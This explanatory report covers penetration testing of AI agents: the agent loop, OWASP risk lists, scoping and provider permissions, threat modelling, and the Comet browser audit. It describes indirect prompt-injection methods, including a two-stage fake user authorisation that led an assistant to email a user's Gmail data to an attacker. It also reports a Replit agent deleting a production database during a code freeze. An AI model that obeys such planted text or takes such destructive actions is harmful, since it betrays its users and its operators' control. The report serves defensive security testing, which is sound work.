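# Penetration testing of AI agents that use files, commands, APIs and cloud platforms

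## What is an AI agent, and what does a penetration test of one examine?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and receive the results. A tool is a function the model can request, such as editing a file, running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or calling another program's API (the interface through which programs make requests of each other). The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the text the model reads, runs the tools and applies permissions. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as do agents that operate a web browser or manage a company's servers.

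A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break a system's security and show what an attacker could do. Companies have long commissioned such tests of their networks and websites. A test of an agent takes in the model, the harness, the tools, the accounts those tools log in with and the machine they run on. An attacker who misleads a chatbot gets bad text. An attacker who misleads an agent may get a deleted folder or a sent email, and the damage happens whether or not anyone reads the agent's reply. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* draws the same line, between bad output and bad outcomes. (Some testers also use AI agents to attack other systems. That is a different subject: here the agent is the target.)

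### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle for Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a nearly identical one for Claude Code. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, while Anthropic uses it for a single round trip between the model and its tools. This report uses Anthropic's definition because testers need the smaller unit.

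The loop begins when the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read before it responds. In Codex, this includes standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, the name of the current folder and the user's request. The model then either answers, which ends the loop, or proposes a tool call. A proposed call is structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The model does not run the tool itself.

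Next, the harness checks the proposed tool call. A developer who builds on Anthropic's software can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. The developer can also add code that inspects, alters or stops a call before it runs. These rules are deterministic controls, meaning that ordinary code enforces them regardless of the model's reasoning. When a call is rejected, the model receives the rejection as the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach. A tester who finds one route blocked therefore has to look for other ways to achieve the same effect.

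If the call passes, the tool runs, but restrictions can differ greatly between tools in the same agent. In Codex, the sandbox described to the model covers only the built-in shell tool. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting the machine or network outside it. Users can also connect MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Bolin writes that tools from these servers must enforce their own limits.

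Finally, the harness appends the tool's output to the context and calls the model again. Anthropic's example is a request to fix failing tests in a file. In the first turn, the agent runs the test suite and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and reruns the tests, which all pass. The model then writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop stops.

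### Where untrusted text gets in

By the end of that small job, the context held the user's request, the output of a test program and the contents of two files. Anyone who could write to those files, including a stranger whose contribution the project had accepted, could have added text to the model's context. Outsiders can do the same through a web page the agent fetches, an email it opens or a reply from an outside service. Each of these inputs crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that trust each other to different degrees.

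Tool results are the main way outside text enters the model's context, but not the only one. An MCP server supplies the descriptions of its own tools, and the harness adds them to the context before the user types anything. Bolin mentions that the server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. The harness sends the accumulated history with each new model call, so text that enters in the second turn is normally still there in the twentieth.

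Prompt injection uses text to make a model do something that its developer or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. This matters most for agents that serve the public and have more authority than the people they talk to, such as a customer-service agent with access to an order database. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read later, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never have had an account on the system. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks of this kind have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases can easily miss a message that reads like ordinary office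 correspondence.

A model can follow commands hidden in data because it receives both through the same channel. Older computer systems had a similar fault. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the phone. Engineers fixed this by giving the commands a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately.

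A language model reads commands and data through a single channel, as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and predicts what comes next. Codex labels each item in the context with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, with the system's instructions ranking above the user's. Training teaches the model to respect that ranking, but nothing forces it to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, describes such measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one. The Centre prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf.

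The UK NCSC describes mitigation of prompt injection as "a vibrant area of research", although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* more harshly presents the agency as dismissing detection and training as doomed. Training can make attacks fail more often, but OpenAI, which sells agents and has a strong incentive to solve the problem, considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. A penetration tester can therefore reasonably assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and spend most of the available time examining what happens when it does.

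### Four kinds of reach

What happens then depends on what the agent can touch.

Files are the most familiar case. An agent ordinarily opens a source file and corrects a mistake in it, but reading alone can cause harm. In the EchoLeak case, hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data that its user had access to, and Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* notes that the victim did not have to click on anything. This was possible because outside text and private data were in the same context. The general remedy is to limit both what the agent can open and where it can send the contents.

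Commands let an agent do nearly anything that a person at the keyboard could. Agents commonly use them to run test suites. The danger is remote code execution, in which an outsider makes a machine run code of their choosing. This can happen when text the outsider controls influences what the agent executes. Security researchers found this vulnerability in AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. Sandboxes reduce what the outsider can achieve, as do allowlists, which block any command not listed.

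An agent uses APIs to act on other people's systems under its user's name, for example to read an inbox and draft an out-of-office reply. eWeek describes an internal OpenAI demonstration in which a planted email made the company's browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a later version against attacks of that type. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends an older remedy that works even when an attack on the model succeeds, which is to build the user's approval into the operation that publishes something on the user's behalf.

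Cloud platforms rent out computing, storage and databases, and an agent with credentials for one can create or destroy these resources. Companies use such agents to monitor running services and release new versions of software. An agent from Replit, which hosts a platform for writing software, deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. This happened without an attacker. Credentials that did not allow deleting live data would have prevented it, and would also stop an attacker who had taken control of the agent from doing the same.

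One shell command can read a file, call an API or change a cloud account, so restricting the agent's file-editing tool does little to protect a file that the shell can also reach. Testers therefore assess the agent's blast radius, meaning everything an attacker could affect after taking control of it. They work this out from the agent's actual permissions, because a product description may omit many of them.

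### How a penetration test differs from other assessments

A penetration test examines one organisation's agent, set up as that organisation uses it, with its real permissions or a close copy of them. A written scope lists what the testers may attack and how. The testers adapt to what they find, combine small weaknesses into larger ones and report the weaknesses they have demonstrated. Clients rarely publish the results, so most public knowledge of agent weaknesses comes from other kinds of work.

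A model safety evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help with a dangerous request. The evaluators usually choose the harness, so a company can learn little from a good result about the credentials it has given its own agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers run on many models or agents to get comparable scores. Those scores can show that one model follows planted instructions half as often as another, but not that a given deployment is safe, partly because an attacker who has studied the target will usually do better than a fixed set of attacks.

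Independent vulnerability researchers pick a product, look for a flaw, report it to the maker and often publish their findings once a fix is out. Their reports are strong evidence that a weakness existed in a named version, but poor evidence of how common it is, because researchers seldom write up the products they failed to break. Bug bounties, which are standing offers by a company to pay outsiders for valid reports, have the same bias and also let participants choose where to look.

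Makers also attack their own products, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated form, in which a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) searches for attacks on the company's browser agent. The resignation email came from that programme. This single demonstration establishes that the attack could work, but not how often it would have worked against ordinary users.

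### The OWASP lists

People who do any of this work need shared names for what they find. Many take them from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software risks. OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors from research and industry, and a review board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the categories with the incidents in the right-hand column.

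| Code | Category | What goes wrong | Incident cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent puts a permitted tool to harmful use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent leaks credentials or uses them beyond their purpose | None named |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is compromised | GitHub MCP exploit |
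| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Text leads to code that nobody meant to run | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile text persists and shapes later sessions | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None named |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through connected systems | None named |
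| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve harm | None named |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent acts against its purpose or conceals what it does | Replit |

The launch post names an incident for six of the ten categories, so the public record behind them is uneven. OWASP (2025) presents the list as a "starting point", and it doesn't specify which accounts a tester should use, which steps to try, when to stop or what counts as a pass. The categories also overlap. The resignation email hijacked the agent's goal, misused a mail tool and drew on the user's identity, so a single attack path falls under three categories. A tester who looked for one example of each category could find all ten and still miss an important attack path. OWASP publishes other material on method and practice, including a guide to threats and mitigations and FinBot,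 a deliberately vulnerable application for training.

OWASP also has a new edition of its older list, which covers applications built on large language models generally. OWASP (2026) dates the edition to 3 August. Anyone who runs an agent needs both this list and the agentic one. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the new edition separates the two lists by the model's role. The older list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with its own tools and memory.

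Several entries moved because of agents. Excessive Agency, the risk that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, rose from sixth to third. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth, and its entry now recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents, because a cheap request can trigger a long, costly chain of tool calls. Prompt injection stayed first, and its description now also covers instructions that persist in an agent's memory. Improper Output Handling fell to tenth, but its entry now also covers terminals, the windows where commands run and print their results.

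The ranking also drew on recorded incidents for the first time, though the practitioners' vote still counted for three-quarters of the result. Invicti reports 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident record alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams defend heavily against injection and few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count isn't enough to confirm it. Attackers may have preferred other methods, or databases built to record software flaws may be a poor place to find a planted email. Votes and incidents agree most clearly on Excessive Agency, according to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, one of the project's backers, in the announcement from OWASP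 (2026).

The new edition advises builders to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit the damage when that happens. The 2025 entry on Excessive Agency had already said that the system receiving a request, rather than the model, should decide whether to allow it. A tester can check this by sending a forbidden request through the agent's own account and seeing whether the receiving system rejects it.

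## How is the scope of the test set?

Testers first list everything that supplies text to the agent or acts on its requests. They need to know that a system exists, and have its owner's permission, before they send it a forbidden request through the agent's account. They and the client then write the scope, including which accounts and methods the testers may use.

### The inventory

An invented software company uses an agent to handle bug reports. Members of the public file tickets on the company's support site. The agent reads the tickets, edits the company's repository (the store of its source code) and runs the test suite in a container, a type of sandbox that shares the host machine's operating system. It calls the ticket system's API to answer customers and a chat service's API to tell staff what it has done. Staff can also give it instructions in the chat. The agent has a cloud role,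 an identity with permissions attached, which lets it read one storage bucket (a named store of files) and start a deployment, which releases a new version of the product.

| Item | In the example | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A rented model, fixed to one dated version | The model provider |
| Harness | Open-source software with the company's settings | An outside project for the code, the company for the settings |
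| Tools | File editor, shell, and connections to tickets, chat and the cloud | The company, except for any MCP server that a vendor runs |
| Input sources | Tickets, chat messages, source files, test output | The public for tickets, staff for most of the rest |
| Identities | Accounts for the repository, tickets and chat, plus the cloud role | The company |
| Data stores | Repository, ticket history, bucket, the agent's logs | The company, mostly on other firms' machines |
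| Downstream systems | Deployment service, live product, staff chat | The company and its suppliers |

The scope includes the model's version because planted text that fails against one version may work against the next. In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, Devansh recommends recording an owner, version and deployment environment for every component.

Testers should identify the agent's tools and permissions from the running system. They can export the cloud role's permissions, read the tool definitions that the harness currently sends to the model, and compare both with a few weeks of logs. If the logs contain calls to a tool that nobody listed, that is already a finding, even though the test hasn't started.

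Some items belong in more than one row. The agent writes to the ticket history and may read it again later, so the history is an input source as well as a data store. Downstream systems are easy to leave out because the agent never logs in to some of them. If the deployment service releases whatever the repository holds, one edited file can change the live product, even though the agent's repository account has no access to that product.

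Published guides can help a team find gaps. Devansh, a security practitioner writing in a personal capacity, divides an AI system into five layers (model, data pipelines, application, autonomous agents and infrastructure) and lists more than 80 questions about them. Several suit the invented company well, including whether the agent can start other agents, where it keeps its memory, and whether anyone can shut it off. Others concern stolen model weights or poisoned training data, and matter little to a company that rents its model. Devansh expects a scope document to run to 10 to 20 pages and complains that some consultants miss 80% of the attack surface, but gives no data for that figure. The baseline for Devansh's playbook is OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, which the 2026 edition has since replaced.

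### A scope for the example agent

Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) is shorter and older, and contains little about agents. Its most useful suggestion is to ask what the worst outcome would be and let the testers try to simulate it. Schellman sells such tests, but the advice is sound. For the invented company, the worst outcome is probably that a stranger files a ticket and customers end up running code the stranger has altered. The scope has to let testers follow that whole path.

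| Reach | In scope | Excluded | Test account | Planted harmless data | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text | Tickets and attachments that the testers write | Real customers' tickets | Two invented customers | Tickets with a unique marker | The agent opens a real customer's ticket |
| Repository | A private copy of the code | The live repository and other projects | A copy of the agent's account, confined to the private copy | A decoy file of false passwords | A change reaches code that anyone else uses |
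| Test container | Commands, files and network egress | Other customers' systems and the cloud provider's own machines | The container's usual user | A marker file outside the container | Testers gain any access outside the container |
| Ticket API | Reading and answering test tickets | Bulk requests and the vendor's own systems | A copy of the agent's ticket account | An invented customer's address and order | A reply goes to a real person |
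| Chat API | Posts in a separate test workspace | Staff channels and attempts to deceive employees | A copy of the agent's chat account | An invented private conversation | A message reaches anyone outside the test team |
| Storage bucket | Reads through the agent's role | Buckets with real data | A copy of the role in a separate cloud account | Invented records, plus a second bucket that the role should not reach | Any real record appears |
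| Deployment | Releases into an isolated environment | The live product | The same copied role | A build that only displays a test label | A release targets anything else |

The scope should also allow testers to combine the rows. Otherwise they could show that a ticket can change a file and that the agent can release a build, but would have no permission to connect the two.

Planted data lets testers prove access without opening real data. If the agent reveals an invented customer's address to the wrong person, that shows the weakness as clearly as a real address would. Testers use the second bucket to check whether the role can access only part of the account, as the company believes. When they reach planted data inside the agreed limits, they record a finding and continue.

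Testers stop when they reach real data. Under Microsoft's rules for people who test its services, a tester who accidentally opens someone else's data must stop immediately, notify Microsoft, delete the data and acknowledge the access in the report, without sharing what they saw. The invented company could adopt the same steps and keep the log entry that records the access.

The test accounts need the same permissions as the agent's real accounts, but on copies of the resources. If an administrator gives the test role fewer permissions to be safe, the testers will miss attacks that would work on the live agent.

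### Chat interface, application or cloud account?

Clients often ask for a narrower scope, such as the chat interface alone. Testers would then message the agent as staff do and read its replies. They might find that it discloses a customer's details or takes orders from someone without the authority to give them. But this scope leaves out tickets, which are the only way for the public to reach the agent. Testers who see only replies would also miss a file that the agent changed without mentioning it.

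A test of the whole application adds the tickets, harness, repository, container and both APIs. It could show that a stranger's ticket leads to altered code. It would end where the agent's requests enter the cloud account, so the testers would not learn whether the role can read more than its one bucket, or what permissions the deployment service uses once the agent has started it. They might report that the agent can start a release but rate this as minor, because they never saw where the release went.

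If the scope includes the cloud account, testers can follow the altered code into a released build. This is the right scope for the invented company because the company's worst outcome involves every layer. It costs more and requires more people to agree. It still leaves out the internal systems of the company's model, ticket and chat suppliers, which the company can't authorise testers to attack. The test also wouldn't show whether employees would believe a false message from the agent, because the table excludes attempts to deceive them.

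If money is short, a shallow test of the whole path would probably help this company more than a thorough test of the chat, because it would at least show whether a ticket can influence a release.

### Whose permission is needed?

The company can authorise attacks on its own settings, accounts and data. Most of these are on suppliers' machines, and each supplier has its own rules.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts without approval. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* limits this to listed services. Customers may not test the AWS services themselves, or infrastructure outside their account. AWS treats "simulated events", which include red-team exercises, simulated phishing and malware tests, as a separate category and requires a request form for them. Because many firms sell agent tests as "AI red teaming", it could be unclear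 which category applies. A client that is unsure should ask AWS before booking the testers. Network stress tests that exceed AWS's limits need a request at least 14 business days ahead.

Some AWS services, such as the call-centre service Connect Customer, don't allow customers to run penetration tests. According to AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, even a test of how much traffic the service can carry needs approval two weeks in advance and has to take place between 6 pm and 6 am local time. If the invented company's agent also answered telephone calls through Connect Customer, the testers would have to exclude the service and rely on AWS's own tests.

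The storage bucket may fall under an AWS restriction. AWS's list of permitted targets, as reproduced by the testing firm Cobalt, includes applications hosted on S3 (Amazon's storage service) but strictly prohibits "targeting S3 buckets". Reading planted files through the agent's role is ordinary use of a permission that the customer granted, so AWS probably doesn't mean to forbid it. But the wording is ambiguous, and Cobalt's copy may be out of date. Testers should check the current policy and get AWS's answer in writing before they access the bucket.

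Since June 2017, testers have not needed Microsoft's approval to run penetration tests on Azure, its cloud platform. An outside tester still needs explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources, which Microsoft won't grant on the customer's behalf. In its rules of engagement, Microsoft encourages testers to try to break out of AI system boundaries, including the restrictions in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), as long as they work inside their own tenant, the customer's separate area of the service. They may also try to break out of some shared containers, but must stop as soon as they succeed.

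Microsoft forbids testers from using credentials that belong to someone else, even ones that have leaked publicly. An agent might find such a credential in a ticket and try it, so the test harness needs a rule that prevents this. Microsoft also forbids denial-of-service tests, which try to overwhelm a system. An agent stuck in a loop could break this rule by accident, so the test environment needs the kind of caps and cut-offs that OWASP recommends.

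Microsoft also prohibits any action beyond an initial proof of concept against its own services, but Schellman urges testers to show the full impact of a weakness. Testers in the example can follow both by pursuing an attack as far as they can through the company's own copied resources and stopping when they find a flaw in the provider's platform.

Google's rules need more interpretation. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* tells customers that they needn't contact the company before a penetration test, provided they follow its acceptable use policy and affect only their own projects. In that policy, which also covers AI agents, Google forbids customers to test its services for limitations or vulnerabilities, or to evade those services' filters, unless their agreement expressly permits it. This probably means that customers may test what they have built but not Google's products, though an agent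 built with Google's agent software is partly both. The FAQ may be outdated, since it still uses the name G Suite, which Google retired in 2020, so the policy and the customer's contract are safer guides.

A cloud provider's permission may not cover other companies in the same group. Microsoft owns GitHub, but its rules of engagement exclude GitHub and refer testers to GitHub's own process. If the invented company used both GitHub and Azure, its testers would have to check both sets of rules, as well as those of the ticket and chat vendors.

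### Permission from the model provider

Testers can easily forget model providers because they may never deal with them directly. But the provider's model still processes every planted ticket, and automated monitoring may flag the ticket as an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that a breach of a provider's usage policy is also a breach of its terms of service, which the provider can enforce by closing accounts or taking legal action.

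Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits security testing with the authorisation of the system's owner. Another clause forbids bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products without Anthropic's prior authorisation, for example by jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules) or prompt injection. A planted ticket that makes the invented agent read the wrong bucket mainly tests its owner's controls, while one that makes the model write malicious software also tests Anthropic's. The clause doesn't clearly separate these cases, so testers of an agent built on Claude should ask Anthropic first.

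Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, gives approved security professionals access to Claude with fewer safeguards. It mainly serves people who use Claude as a tool in security work. The Usage Policy still applies in full, so enrolled testers still need permission to attack an agent. A firm approved for work on its own systems must apply separately for client work. In-house teams that want access for offensive testing must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. If the agent under test runs in an account with reduced safeguards, the scope should record that, because the live agent might refuse a request that the test copy accepts.

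In 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A company that hires testers for its own agent could argue that it solicited the test, but OpenAI could reply that OpenAI itself did not. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses the company may prohibit, so written clearance is sensible here too.

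OpenAI also restricts what users can test with its red-teaming service. *Red teaming* requires users to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. It also requires them to get OpenAI's written permission before using the service to look for vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code. The invented company's harness is open source, so testers would need that permission to examine it with this service.

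A company that reaches its model through a reseller must also follow the reseller's rules. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, requires prior approval for red teaming. Customers who red team without it risk losing access to particular providers or their whole account. If the test and the live agent share an account, a ban during the test would also take down the live agent. A separate account avoids this, but the company should open it with the provider's knowledge, because Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection.

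### Where the tester starts

The scope also sets what the testers know and can do on the first day. The usual reference for this planning is NIST Special Publication 800-115, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). It distinguishes external from internal viewpoints, and overt from covert tests. The distinction between external and internal is less clear for an agent, because a stranger with no account can still put text into its context.

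For the invented company, the outsider is someone who can only file a ticket. Tests from this position show what any member of the public could do. An ordinary user is an employee who can instruct the agent in the chat but has no access to the cloud account. Testing as this user shows whether the agent will do things for employees that they couldn't do themselves. An insider might be a developer who can change the repository or the agent's standing instructions. Testing as an insider shows how much damage one dishonest employee or one stolen developer account could cause.

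Testers can also start with the agent's own credentials and use its tools directly, as if they had already fooled the model. This tests the deterministic controls regardless of how the model would respond, and it might save days of writing prompts. It can't show how easily a stranger could fool the model, so the plan should include some attempts that start with a ticket.

Deciding whether to give testers the source code involves a similar trade-off. Testers without it learn what an outsider could discover in the same number of days. Access to the code, the harness settings and the logs lets them find attack paths that trial and error would miss, and choose among them using a threat model (a structured account of who might attack and how). Real attackers may have months to prepare, and anyone can read the code of an open-source harness, so in a test of a week or two, giving testers the code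 is usually the better use of the money.

A covert test, which most staff don't know about, can show whether anyone notices an attack. Someone who can stop the agent still has to know about the test.

### Rules of engagement

The NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues (2008) describes rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints on how a test proceeds, settled before it starts, and includes a template for them. It warns that testers may hold back so much that they learn too little, or may disrupt the system they are examining. To limit the danger, it recommends skilled testers, thorough plans, logs of the testers' activity, work outside office hours and tests on duplicates of live systems.

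Most of this also applies to agents, but testing at night may help less. An agent that handles tickets around the clock is as busy at 3 am as at noon, and fewer people are awake to reject a release the agent shouldn't have started.

The duplicate is usually a staging environment, a copy of the live system on which developers try out changes. Most of the attacks in the example should be run there. But the copy can come to differ from the live system. A developer may have given the staging agent an administrator's role for convenience, which would produce false alarms, or turned off its ability to deploy, which would hide a real weakness. Testers should therefore list any differences in model versions, tools, permissions and harness settings. They can do much of this by reading the live system's configuration, without attacking the system.

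A staging environment may also share a chat workspace, an email service or a password with the live system. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real systems outside their test environments. The test environment therefore needs its own isolation, which testers verify separately from the agent's sandbox.

Before the first attack, testers can try harmless connections from inside the environment to addresses it shouldn't reach, then check the network's records to confirm that they failed. They should also search the environment for live credentials, because one production password in a forgotten settings file can give the agent access to production systems. Testers need to repeat both checks whenever someone changes the environment, and a person should watch its outgoing connections while the agent runs.

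Logs of an ordinary penetration test help the client tell the testers' activity from a real attack in the same week. The log of an agent test also needs to include the full context, each proposed tool call, the harness's decision, the result, and the model's version and settings. Devansh points out that a model may respond differently to the same input if given it twice, which makes results harder to reproduce and is one reason testers repeat their attempts. The log is sometimes the only evidence that an attack worked. It may also contain private messages or passwords, so the scope should say who can read it and where it is stored.

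Cleanup is harder than in a conventional test because an agent copies what it reads. Text from a planted ticket may survive in a summary, a chat message, a code comment or the agent's long-term memory, and the agent could act on it weeks later. Unique markers help testers search for copies, but a paraphrase may omit them. Restoring the whole environment from a pre-test snapshot is more reliable. The client then closes the test accounts and removes the decoy files and builds. Devansh recommends that testers destroy all test data after the engagement, but the client may need some of it to check a fix. The scope should therefore set a deletion date after any retest.

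The scope should list the people to contact during the test, with their telephone numbers. Devansh lists an engagement lead, a technical contact, someone to receive critical findings and a legal contact for questions about scope. An agent test also needs someone who can stop the harness and disable the cloud role at any hour. Stopping the harness may not halt a release that has already begun, so the list should include whoever can cancel or reverse it. The team should rehearse the shutdown before the first attack.

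Someone on the list should also hold the signed authorisations. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any test on its platform, even a valid one. If its automated systems flag a test, the testers must respond with the customer's authorisation and a description of the work in scope, which is much faster if they have the documents at hand.

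## How do testers trace a path from untrusted text to a harmful action?

Once the client has signed the scope, the testers choose which attacks to try. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch, 2025), a set of NVIDIA slides from the Black Hat security conference, gives two conditions for any attack on an AI application. The attacker needs a way to get text to the model, and that text must be able to trigger an effect further along. Testers can therefore list the places where text gets in and the effects it could trigger, then look for routes between them. These routes are the core of an agent's threat model.

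### From inputs to paths

The testers begin with the inventory and mark every input that an outsider can influence. At the invented software company, these inputs include tickets, test output if the tests print text from a ticket, and source files if strangers can contribute code.

Reading the harness's code is often the quickest way to find the rest of the path. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) includes a code review of Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. The files that assemble its prompt placed text from web pages at the end, and language models tend to give disproportionate attention to text in that position. The prompt also contained no warning about instructions in the web text.

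Next, the testers list the tools and what each one can change, disclose or start. A tool's name may not show everything it can do. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can also send out private data by including it in the address it requests.

The third step is to draw the trust zones. The security company Trail of Bits (2025) does this with a process called TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). Its analysts put a trust boundary wherever a security control governs, or should govern, a connection between two components, and they group components that share boundaries into a zone. The invented company has at least four zones: the public, the agent's context, the company's own accounts and data, and the model provider's servers. A new tool can connect two zones that were separate, which is one reason Trail of Bits advises clients in *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) to keep the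 threat model up to date as development continues.

The testers then match inputs to effects. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) does this by following data across each boundary and writing a threat scenario for every crossing. The invented agent has four kinds of input (tickets, chat messages, source files and test output) and six main effects (editing a file, running a command, answering a ticket, posting in the chat, reading the storage bucket and starting a deployment). That makes 24 pairs, not counting loops. In a loop, the agent might write a comment into a source file on Monday and read it on Tuesday. Lynch warns that the number of paths grows exponentially once a workflow can repeat steps. Testers can't test every path, so they do better to start from the worst outcomes and work backwards.

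Some paths pass through more than one model. Brauchler (2025) says in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, slides from the security firm NCC Group, that a model deserves exactly as much trust as its least trusted input. If one model summarises a stranger's ticket for another, testers should mark the summary as untrusted too, because the stranger has influenced it.

Finally, testers try each chosen path with the harmless markers agreed in the scope. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on browser agents, describes a procedure they could copy. The researchers defined success before each test, filled a sandbox with synthetic private data, and reset it to the same state before every attempt. A checker then examined the agent's final answer, the changes in the sandbox, or both. The researchers also paired every attacked web page with a control page that lacked only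 the planted instruction. Without a control, testers can mistake something the agent does anyway for the result of their attack.

### The Comet audit

The AI search company Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits did the work in April 2025 and published an account of it in February 2026. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* is one of the few public accounts of a commissioned test of an agent.

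Comet's sidebar assistant can read the current page and the browsing history, and operate the browser much as a person would. The testers divided the system into two main trust zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. The machine held the browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files that can keep a user logged in to websites), and the servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history moved data between these zones. An attacker who could steer the tools might therefore take private data from accounts where the user was logged in, or act in the user's name.

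The testers built several attacks with the same goal. In each, the user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent email from the user's logged-in Gmail account to the attacker's server. The attacks drew on four techniques, often in combination:

- directions on the page about how to summarise it, which the assistant tended to follow
- a false security measure, such as a test to prove that the visitor is genuine
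- text laid out to resemble instructions from the system
- text laid out to resemble a message from the user

One attack worked in two stages. A false user message claimed that the user had authorised sharing private information, and a second page then relied on that permission. The assistant could not reliably tell that neither message came from the user. It also had access to Gmail during a task that only required reading one page, and the company could have restricted that access without improving the model.

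Another attack included a fake system warning in which the testers had accidentally misspelt three words. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concluded that the attack needed the errors to work, but doesn't explain why. It also doesn't say how many times the testers tried each version, so chance may account for part of the difference.

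Testers have to log the exact attack text, including any mistakes, so that others can reproduce the finding. A developer who tidies up the wording before trying it could see the attack fail and close the report, even though nothing in the product has changed. A failed attack can also be misleading after a repair, so a retest should include variations on the original text as well as repeated attempts.

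Trail of Bits made five recommendations to companies that build AI into their products:

1. Map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment, in a threat model that covers risks specific to AI.
2. Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different validation rules.
3. Build a library of prompt injection techniques, including social engineering and attacks in several steps, and run it against the system regularly.
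4. Give the agent only the permissions its main job requires, and check what it can actually reach.
5. Validate, sanitise and monitor the text that goes into the model, as with any other untrusted input.

The fourth would have done the most to limit the theft of email, because a summariser without access to Gmail can't send anyone's messages. It is also the hardest for Perplexity to accept fully, because people want a browser agent partly so it can use their accounts. The model can only partly achieve the second, because it receives all its text through one channel, but the harness can track where each piece came from.

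### Perplexity's response

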